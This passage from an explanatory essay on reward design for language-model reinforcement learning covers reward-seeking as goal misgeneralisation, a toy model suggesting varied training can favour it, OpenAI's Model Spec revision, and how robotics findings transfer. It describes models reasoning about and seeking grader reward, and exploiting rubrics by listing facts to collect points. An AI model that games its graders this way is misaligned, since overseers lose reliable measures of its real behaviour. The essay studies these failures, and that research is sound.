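The versions of o3 tested had received no safety training, so these results do not describe the model OpenAI released. The size of the trend also varied between tasks, and the effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatic tests, and did not find it. One negative result cannot show whether the difference comes from the model, the amount of training or the tests used.

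Reward-seeking is a kind of goal misgeneralisation, but varying the training environments, which worked with CoinRun's levels, may not fix it. A reward-seeking language model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well wherever its behaviour is graded, so training does not penalise it. Højmark and colleagues expect problems to appear where the grader is absent, mistaken or unable to affect the model.

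### Why varied training might make this worse

In robotics, more varied training was mostly a protection against surprises. For language models it may also encourage reward-seeking. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how. It gives the expected reward in one environment as

p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward, S is the average reward on those attempts, and L is the average reward on the other attempts. In the toy model, L is the local skill, because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not transfer to others.

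Suppose p is 0.01, S is 0.6 and L is 0.4. Reasoning about reward yields more reward, but the model rarely does it, so training seldom reinforces it. In the toy model, the initial pressure on p is p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.002. The pressure on the local skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L), or about 0.24. The local skill therefore improves about 120 times as fast and soon removes the advantage of reasoning about reward.

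If the same amount of training is spread over 100 similar environments, each local skill gets a hundredth of the practice, and the pressure on it falls to about 0.0024. Reasoning about reward still gets the full 0.002 if it transfers perfectly between environments. The two pressures are then nearly equal, and further variety would favour reward-seeking. If the reasoning is rarer at the start, it takes more environments for training to favour it.

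The calculation depends on convenient assumptions, including perfect transfer for one strategy and none for the others. *Physics of RL* itself warns against taking the details too seriously. Commenters on the post point out that useful skills such as arithmetic also transfer widely, so variety should favour them too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring why traits become more common during training and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If the prediction holds for the largest models, developers cannot rely on variety alone to correct a flawed grader.

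Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report evidence that good habits learned in training also carry over to other situations. They built realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction under pressure, and trained models on them. People still chose which traits to reward and which situations would test them.

### Where detailed written guidance runs out

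OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. It revised the document on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context to understand what people intend.

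OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as its reason that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. This is a developer's view of its own product, not an experimental result, but it fits the evidence from robotics that designers cannot foresee every setting.

In the revised document, OpenAI still limits the model's judgement with firm safety boundaries and an order of priority among instructions. It had earlier said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants its models to pursue on their own.

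Broad values also need interpretation, which examples can provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples, several principles would support the same answer. Such examples cannot teach a model which principle should take priority when they conflict. Rewards written for easy environments were uninformative for a similar reason.

### How far the robotics findings carry over

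The mistake that most of the experts made in Hungry-Thirsty is less likely in language model training, because when a finished response receives a single score, the model cannot collect reward repeatedly. The proportion of experts who wrote invalid rewards therefore doesn't indicate how often language model objectives fail. The mistake can still occur when developers reward intermediate steps in a long task, or when a rubric gives a point for every relevant fact and the model learns to list as many as it can.

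Errors in the relative sizes of terms carry over to language models more directly. The chest-pain rubric has the same fault as the driving rewards that tolerated frequent crashes, and designers can check for it in the same way, by comparing the scores of complete outcomes before training. This check may even suit language models better, because a person can compare two imaginary medical answers more easily than two imaginary robot trajectories.

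Language model developers are less able to fix mistakes in a reward by searching for a better one. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection spent four weeks and used about 10,500 graphics processors on reinforcement learning for its Beam model. Eureka tested hundreds of candidate rewards on simulated robots, but nobody could repeat a run of Beam's size that many times. Small trials are affordable (the grader in *Autorubric* cost about $12), but a reward chosen on a small model may not suit a larger one, just as rewards tuned on one robot learner often failed with another.

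The analogy is weakest where no agreed task metric exists. In code and mathematics, a good set of tests can serve as the metric, so the findings about reward search should apply fairly well. For advice or conversation, a developer cannot calculate whether a reward's best policy is the right one, because people disagree about what the right one is. For GPT-4o, users' reactions, automated evaluation results and expert testers' judgments conflicted, and OpenAI had no other score that could resolve the conflict. Researchers can still choose a metric for comparing written and generated objectives, but that choice may determine which does better. In *Writer-R1*, generated rubrics matched or beat human ones on a score for revised writing. *RubricRAG* measured how closely generated rubrics resembled human ones, so by definition they could not beat the human rubrics.
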